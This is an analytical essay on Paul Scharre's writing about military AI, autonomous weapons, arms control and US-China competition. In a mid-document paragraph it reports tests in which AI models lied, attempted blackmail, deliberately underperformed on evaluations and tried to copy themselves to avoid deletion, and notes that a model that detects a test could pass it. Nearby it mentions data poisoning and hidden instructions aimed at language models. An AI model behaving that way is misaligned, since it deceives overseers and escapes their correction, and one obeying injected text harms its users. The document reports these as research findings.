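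Scharre's forecast is also slower than its publicity suggests. CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) promotes the interview with the claim that "we are hurtling toward" the singularity, but Scharre spoke of several decades. He wrote about swarms for CNAS as early as 2014, and in the interview he said that the tens of thousands of drones at the front in Ukraine were still mostly under remote control and did not really cooperate. Ammunition, fuel and distance limit the pace of a ground war however fast the software runs. Scharre expects AI to spread fastest in cyberwarfare, which has fewer such limits.

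His work on accidents gives another reason for doubt. A side whose machines decide quickly and badly may shoot down its own aircraft and then switch the machines off, as happened with the Patriot. Speed is an advantage only if the decisions are good enough, and how good they must be will differ between missile defence and a decision to cross a border. Scharre seems to accept this. He told Rodriguez that autonomous weapons might make sense in some parts of a battlefield, but that human control matters greatly for preventing escalation. A commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not start a war, and trust them to work out what that means.

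The stakes are highest in nuclear command, where planners want weapons always to work when a leader gives a valid order and never to go off otherwise. Many safeguards against an unauthorised launch also make an authorised one harder. Scharre sees a legitimate case for using AI here, because better detection could give leaders more than the few minutes they now have to judge a warning.

Scharre's cautionary example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov distrusted the system and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He called the ground radar stations, which had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction, although he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50. Software could also have checked the radars, but it would have been harder to program it to allow for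 errors by its own satellites or to flag a five-missile attack as unusual. Unlike the Patriot crews, Petrov also had a second source of information and a reason to doubt the first.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded to use Anthropic's Claude models without the company's guardrails. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of domestic mass surveillance and weapons that choose whom to kill. Scharre responded on March 4 in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare*. He wrote that how people would keep control of warfare at machine speed was a more fundamental question than the immediate dispute over whether a company should be able to limit the military's use of its product. He did not take a side in that dispute.

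Scharre wrote that the Pentagon needs to adopt AI faster, but that it is a fallacy to blame ethics or policy for the delay. He instead blamed "sclerotic bureaucracies", slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change. He does not regard autonomy as inherently illegal or unethical, but he wants rules because militaries need weapons that work as intended. The Pentagon made much the same case for its 2012 directive.

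Scharre offers no figures for what causes the delays, but his claim fits what is known of the directive. For years no weapon was known to have gone through its senior review, so the directive is unlikely to have delayed much. But bureaucracy and safety are harder to separate than he suggests, because testing takes time, needs signatures and can look like red tape to a programme manager with a deadline. Scharre praised the Pentagon's new AI strategy for its focus on speed and added that its processes for checking AI "will need to catch up". Until they did, the military would be using systems it had not fully checked.

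He lists many ways such systems could fail. Language models generate false information and tend to give answers that users want to hear, so an AI analyst might give officers evidence for what they already believe about an enemy. An enemy could corrupt the training data, hide instructions in text that the model processes or plant false information for it to retrieve. Failures could also spread. The Stuxnet cyber weapon, aimed at Iranian centrifuges, reached computers in 150 countries by his account, but its safeguards prevented collateral damage. Russia's NotPetya worm had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage.

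Scharre also calls AI scheming, in which a system secretly works against its user or developer, "a new kind of insider threat". He points to tests in which models lied, attempted blackmail, deliberately did badly on evaluations and tried to copy themselves to avoid deletion. The comparison with a disloyal employee is useful because security staff keep monitoring people after clearing them. Scheming also reveals a gap in his earlier work. In the accidents of 2003, nothing was trying to deceive the crew, and more realistic testing might have revealed the faults. A model that behaves well because it detects a test could pass every trial that Directive 3000.09 requires. Scharre therefore calls for new ways to evaluate AI systems and to monitor them in use.

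Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the directive, and Lauren Kahn argue in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026) that autonomous weapons and frontier AI safety are different problems. They are plainly right about a weapon like the Harpy, a radar-hunting drone with no capacity to scheme. The two problems overlap when a general-purpose model helps to choose targets or directs other weapons, and Scharre's article is mostly about that kind of use.

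### *The AGI Moment* and the AI Policy Lab

The work of CNAS's programme on Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability includes Scharre's guide to the revised directive and commentary on AI-enabled nuclear weapons and AI-written propaganda. In December 2025 CNAS (2025) announced three new staff for this work. Over the previous year, it had covered chip smuggling to China, AI-enabled cyber weapons and whether different military autonomous systems can work together.

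On September 21, 2026, Scharre published the report *The AGI Moment*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. According to CNAS's summary, he opens by saying that the age of AI has arrived but that its meaning "is not yet clear". He describes general-purpose systems as still advancing towards human-level performance.

CNAS launched an AI Policy Lab on November 10. In the announcement, which Targeted News Service carried, CNAS called the lab a major expansion of more than a decade of work on AI and national security. Scharre's role in the lab, if he has one, is unconfirmed.

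## Two books, their arguments and their reception

Scharre has set out his views at greatest length in two books for general readers. W. W. Norton published both while he was at CNAS. *Army of None* (2018) is about autonomous weapons, and *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) is about the competition between the United States and China over AI. He does not appear to have written a third. 80,000 Hours credited him with these two in December 2025, and *The AGI Moment* is a think-tank report rather than a book.

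### Reporting and argument in *Army of None*

For the first book, Scharre interviewed Pentagon leaders, a captain who had worked with the Navy's Aegis missile defences, and prominent supporters of a ban, including Jody Williams, who shared a Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines. At the Naval Postgraduate School in California he watched two swarms of ten Styrofoam drones fight each other. Sean Welsh, who studies moral decision-making by machines, reviewed the book in 2018 and found Scharre sympathetic to the Pentagon but fair to the other side.

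The argument starts from the idea that autonomy is the freedom people give a machine to do some task, in some setting, for some time. In that sense, a thermostat is autonomous. The same weapon can be free in one task and not in another. A person picks the enemy ship for the US Long Range Anti-Ship Missile to attack, but the missile finds its own way around defences it meets en route. The X-47B, an experimental Navy drone, landed itself on an aircraft carrier but carried no weapons.

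Autonomous weapons existed before the debate about them began. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that flew a search pattern over the horizon, looking for Soviet ships. The Navy withdrew it in the 1990s. When Scharre asked why such weapons had not spread, people familiar with the missile told him that it was expensive, ships carried only a few, and nobody wanted to fire one without knowing whether there was a target. He expects drones to remove that objection, because a drone that finds nothing can fly home.

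Jamming is a stronger reason to make weapons autonomous. If an enemy cuts the radio link to a drone over North Korea and the drone then finds a mobile missile launcher, its designers must already have decided whether it may attack. Speed is another reason, because a crew cannot handle dozens of incoming missiles one at a time. As Michael Klare noted in his review for *Arms Control Today*, Scharre thought the main reason for building fully autonomous weapons was the belief that rivals would build them, which he called a risk of "self-fulfilling prophecy".

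Military culture, however, works against the adoption of combat drones. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that the X-47B was meant to lead to a stealth combat drone, but naval aviators did not want one. The Navy chose to build a robotic tanker instead, since pilots do not aspire to fly tankers.

### Flash war

Scharre uses stock market flash crashes to explain how machines could escalate a war. In the flash crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Trading firms keep their algorithms secret, so nobody can test beforehand how the programs will interact. The programs respond to one another in milliseconds, and one wave of selling can set off the next. Some traders also learn to exploit programs whose behaviour they can predict.

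Circuit breakers in stock markets work because a single authority can halt all trading at once, but no such authority exists between enemies at war. If a commander paused only his own machines, the enemy's could keep firing, and an enemy who learned what triggered the pause could trigger it deliberately. Scharre therefore wants each military to build limits into its own weapons, so that after a certain point a person must act before an attack can continue. These limits could contain a malfunction, but they would do less to control two sets of machines that are working as designed and responding to each other.

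Scharre's forecast is less dramatic than the phrase "flash war" suggests. In 2018 he called such a war between physical robots "probably not that plausible", because they take time to move and people could begin to react. He was more worried about cyberspace. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said there were no real historical examples of accidental wars, and he doubted that a collision between drones would start a full-scale war unless leaders wanted an excuse. He fears that neither government would know whether the other had intended the collision, and that public anger would make it harder to back down.

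### The legal and moral cases

The laws of war regulate the effects of attacks and do not require a person to choose each target. Attackers may not target civilians, cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, or attack people who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. Scharre argues that a robotic vessel hunting submarines could probably comply today, because a large metal object deep under water is likely to be a military submarine, though it may be a friendly one. Complying would be far harder in a city, and recognizing genuine surrender is hard anywhere. If designers programmed a machine to spare anyone who waved a white cloth, enemy soldiers could wave one and keep advancing.

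Opponents of a new treaty say the law already forbids most of what people fear. Some add that machines might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, which Scharre considers a very strong argument. Bombers in the Second World War devastated whole cities to hit factories, and guided weapons have since made such destruction unnecessary. AI could make attacks even more precise, provided the military using it wants to spare civilians.

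The case for a ban rests partly on doubt that governments would honour that proviso. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2020), Scharre compared autonomous weapons with landmines. Armies may lawfully lay mines if they mark and record the minefields, but many scattered them from the air, and campaigners concluded that governments could not be trusted with them. He called the same reasoning about autonomous weapons "pretty reasonable and defensible". Another worry is that dictators could turn the weapons on their own people, because machines would not refuse to fire as troops sometimes do.

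A moral argument also applies even if the machines make no mistakes. This argument is that someone should be troubled by killing, because a society in which nobody is may fight more wars. Scharre is drawn to this view but recognizes that it leaves the distress to a small number of soldiers, including friends of his.

### Restraint without a ban

Scharre ends *Army of None* by calling for restraint, but not a complete ban. He asks governments to agree on which uses of autonomy go too far. In his account of arms control, a ban is more likely to work if the weapon seems horrible and has little military value, and if few countries need to cooperate. Governments banned blinding lasers fairly easily. Between the world wars they failed to ban submarines and bombers, which were too useful to give up, and autonomous weapons look useful too.

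He also distrusted the countries that supported a ban. None was a major military power, and he thought most were trying "to tie the hands of more powerful nations". Welsh pointed out that China had announced support for some kind of ban in April 2018, after the book went to print, though with an unusual definition of the weapons. Welsh also noted that campaigners, rather than great powers, had led the push for the landmine treaty.

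Scharre argued in 2025 that the landmine campaign belonged to the years after the Cold War. He said governments had looked at mines differently since Russia invaded Ukraine, and that anyone who wanted to deny Ukrainians a useful weapon needed a very good reason. He still maintained that no major military power supported a ban on autonomous weapons. That is true only if China is left out, though China's position may not count for much given the definition it uses.

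He thinks narrower agreements are more feasible. One would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a principle Presidents Biden and Xi have already endorsed. Another, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near each other in peacetime. He also wants countries to spread good testing practices, since they rarely benefit when their own weapons malfunction.

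His boldest suggestion is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In 2018 he described the case for one without endorsing it, and by 2025 he called the idea "worth exploring". He argues that such weapons are less valuable than those that attack radars or ships, and that the public finds them more repellent. A crew can climb out of a tank that a machine has targeted, but "you can't stop being a person". Scharre concedes that the war in Ukraine weakens his case, because jamming gives both armies a reason to want drones that can hunt soldiers without a pilot.

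### *Slaughterbots* and other objections

His sharpest public quarrel with supporters of a ban was over *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which terrorists use tiny autonomous drones to commit mass killings. In an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which CNAS (2017) excerpted, he called it "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed but, according to Mind Matters (2018), rejected the assumptions that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks.

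The campaigners replied point by point. In his response, excerpted by CNAS (2018), Scharre wrote that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about how institutions will react to it. The war in Ukraine has since weakened part of his case. He himself says the small drones at the front are hard to defend against. But people still pilot most of them, and they are battlefield weapons, unlike the drones used for massacres in the film.

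Other critics think he worries too much. Welsh's only complaint was that Scharre was a little dismissive of machines' ability to make moral decisions, and it has become more convincing as language models have improved. National-security colleagues used to tell Scharre that he had watched too many *Terminator* films. He replies that they now take drone swarms seriously. That shows their opinion has changed, but not that he is right about the danger. Automatic missile defences have also existed for decades without starting a war. Scharre answers that militaries have seldom used the automatic modes in combat, so the good record is based on little experience.

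### The UN decision of November 2026

By Scharre's count, diplomats at the United Nations had spent a total of about five weeks on autonomous weapons over the five years to 2018. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Pressure for a treaty had grown considerably by the convention's review conference in November 2026. In late October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

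The conference ended before dawn on November 21 with a much weaker decision. Countries agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s reporting and blames Russian objections. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an agency report in The New Indian Express, presents the same decision as progress but notes that the United States and Russia were reluctant. Both accounts are fair, since the parties now have a mandate to write rules but any one of them can still block the text.

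The result supports Scharre's judgement that a ban is unrealistic for now. In Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, he had said the question was what the United States, Russia and China could all accept. But the consensus rule also threatens his narrower limits, since Russia could just as easily veto a ban on weapons that target people. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as they did over landmines, and get a stronger treaty, but the main military powers would probably not sign it.

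### Four sources of power in *Four Battlegrounds*

The second book is about which countries will gain power from AI. Scharre compares AI with the industrial revolution, when countries that industrialised late fell far behind. According to his article on the arms race, which CNAS (2021) excerpted, China's share of world manufacturing fell from about a third in 1790 to 6 per cent in 1900, while Europe's rose from about a quarter to 62 per cent. Coal and steel became measures of national strength. He argues that the equivalents for AI are data, compute, talent and institutions. He leaves out algorithms, though they are essential, because they spread too quickly to give any country a lasting advantage.

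In a 2023 CFR podcast, *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, Scharre disputes the common assumption that China leads in data because it has more internet users and a government that watches them. He says the number of users each company has is what matters, and Facebook and YouTube each had more than 2 billion worldwide, against 1.2 billion for China's WeChat. The Chinese government also restricts what companies may collect. Data is also useful only for particular purposes, so pictures of Chinese faces do little to train AI for a fighter aircraft. By 2025 he considered the two countries roughly even.

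Scharre judges that the United States has a commanding lead in computing power. China was importing more than $400 billion of chips a year. Taiwan made 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, using American technology, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands controlled 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration used this position to cut China off from the best AI chips.

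Scharre said in 2023 that without advanced chips China "simply can't compete" at the most advanced level. That was too strong, since Chinese companies now make the best AI models that anyone can download, and these are only some months behind the leading American systems. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a congressional report that names Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies using Chinese models. Scharre's point about algorithms has held up better than his point about chips. The chip advantage also depends on policy. President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 processors to China with a 25 per cent fee, according to Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. Scharre has warned that selling advanced chips to China would give the advantage away.

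On talent, Scharre reports that China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, but that more than half of its best computer-science undergraduates went to the United States for graduate school, and 90 per cent of those who took a doctorate there stayed. He concludes that closing the door to Chinese scientists would be one of the worst mistakes Washington could make, even allowing for espionage. In 2025 he described US immigration policy as "shooting ourselves in the foot".

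A country's institutions determine whether it can use its resources. Between the wars, Britain had the same aircraft technology as the United States and Japan, but it fell behind in carrier aviation because its armed services squabbled. Scharre considers the American and Chinese militaries roughly level in this respect. He estimated that the US military was at least five years behind the frontier of AI, and perhaps ten, so a lead of a few months for American laboratories makes little difference to it. Lawfare reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has since ordered the military to put AI into many of its systems. By Scharre's reasoning, the order is only a start, just as a company that buys every employee a chatbot subscription has not yet changed how it works.

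The Center for European Policy Analysis notes that an "artful selection" of statistics can support any story about who is ahead in AI, though its own review points to an American lead. Scharre's four categories help organise the evidence, but he has no formula for weighing them against each other. In 2025 he bet that adoption would matter most, though he finds it the hardest category in which to judge which country leads.

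### No arms race, but a race to cut corners

A review in the *Journal of Democracy*, *Reimagining Democracy’s Defense* (2023), opens by suggesting that an AI arms race is under way. Scharre rejects the term for military AI. Scholars use it when rivals drive each other to spend abnormally large amounts on defence, as Britain and Germany did on battleships before 1914. Bloomberg journalists went through the Pentagon's budget and put AI at about 1 per cent of it, a share Scharre described as "not even a priority".

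The figure is weaker evidence than he makes it sound. It was a couple of years old when he cited it in 2025, and he acknowledged that the Pentagon did not know the true number. As a share of the budget, it also measures how large spending is, while an arms race depends on how fast spending grows and why. A small budget that doubled every year in response to China would fit the scholars' definition better than a large one that did not grow.

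Scharre warns in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that belief in a race may lead governments to skimp on testing, a concern that does not depend on the budget. In 2025 he worried that China's military, feeling behind, might deploy a drone with a high failure rate simply because Xi Jinping had ordered it. But the clearest statement of that attitude has come from the US, where Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully share its users' aims.

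Scharre does not always keep to his own distinction. He talks of an "arms race in speed", and TIME reported in 2023 that he feared a lack of coordination could lead to a dangerous arms race.

### Reviews of the second book

Military and trade reviewers liked *Four Battlegrounds*. Bunker (2023), reviewing it for the US Army War College, called it "readable" and "tightly structured", and Publishers Weekly called it a "no-nonsense warning". Others objected to its treatment of China. Cochrane, in *Power in the Age of AI*, found two of its eight parts "largely anti-China", though he thought the opening account of the four sources useful. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong called the book thoughtful but was angry at Scharre "for trying to steer us toward war" without justifying one.

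That last charge goes too far. Scharre recommends export controls, university funding and openness to Chinese scientists, and he wants agreements with Beijing on nuclear weapons and military incidents. His hostility is towards the Communist Party's surveillance, for which he has plenty of evidence, including his estimate of 200 cameras in Tiananmen Square alone. He also rejects a common claim in Washington that China will automate its forces because it distrusts its soldiers, since the Chinese officers he has talked to are wary of AI too.

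A better criticism is that the book reinforces the belief Scharre warns about. He writes that if the United States moves slowly, it "could cede military dominance" to a "rising and revisionist China", and an official who reads that is more likely to hurry than to order more tests. Scharre would answer that the United States can adopt AI quickly and still test it well, but he has yet to show how a government under that pressure would do both.

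### Honours

*Army of None* won the 2019 William E. Colby Award, which Norwich University presents for a first book on military history, intelligence or international affairs. Bill Gates named it one of his five favourite books of 2018, and *The Economist* named it one of the top five books for understanding modern warfare, according to CFR. *Four Battlegrounds* was one of NPR's "Books We Love" in 2023, according to the publisher's description on the website Shepherd. That year TIME included Scharre in its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

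Only the Colby Award is a literary prize. TIME's list is a judgement about influence, and the rest are recommendations by a reader or by editors. They are all good evidence that Scharre explains a technical subject well and that people outside the Pentagon read him. None of them was a test of his forecasts, and Gates and the Colby judges chose *Army of None* before anyone could have known whether it was right about drones. According to TIME's profile, his worry about accidents was a minority view among national-security experts, so his place on the list did not mean that his colleagues agreed with him.
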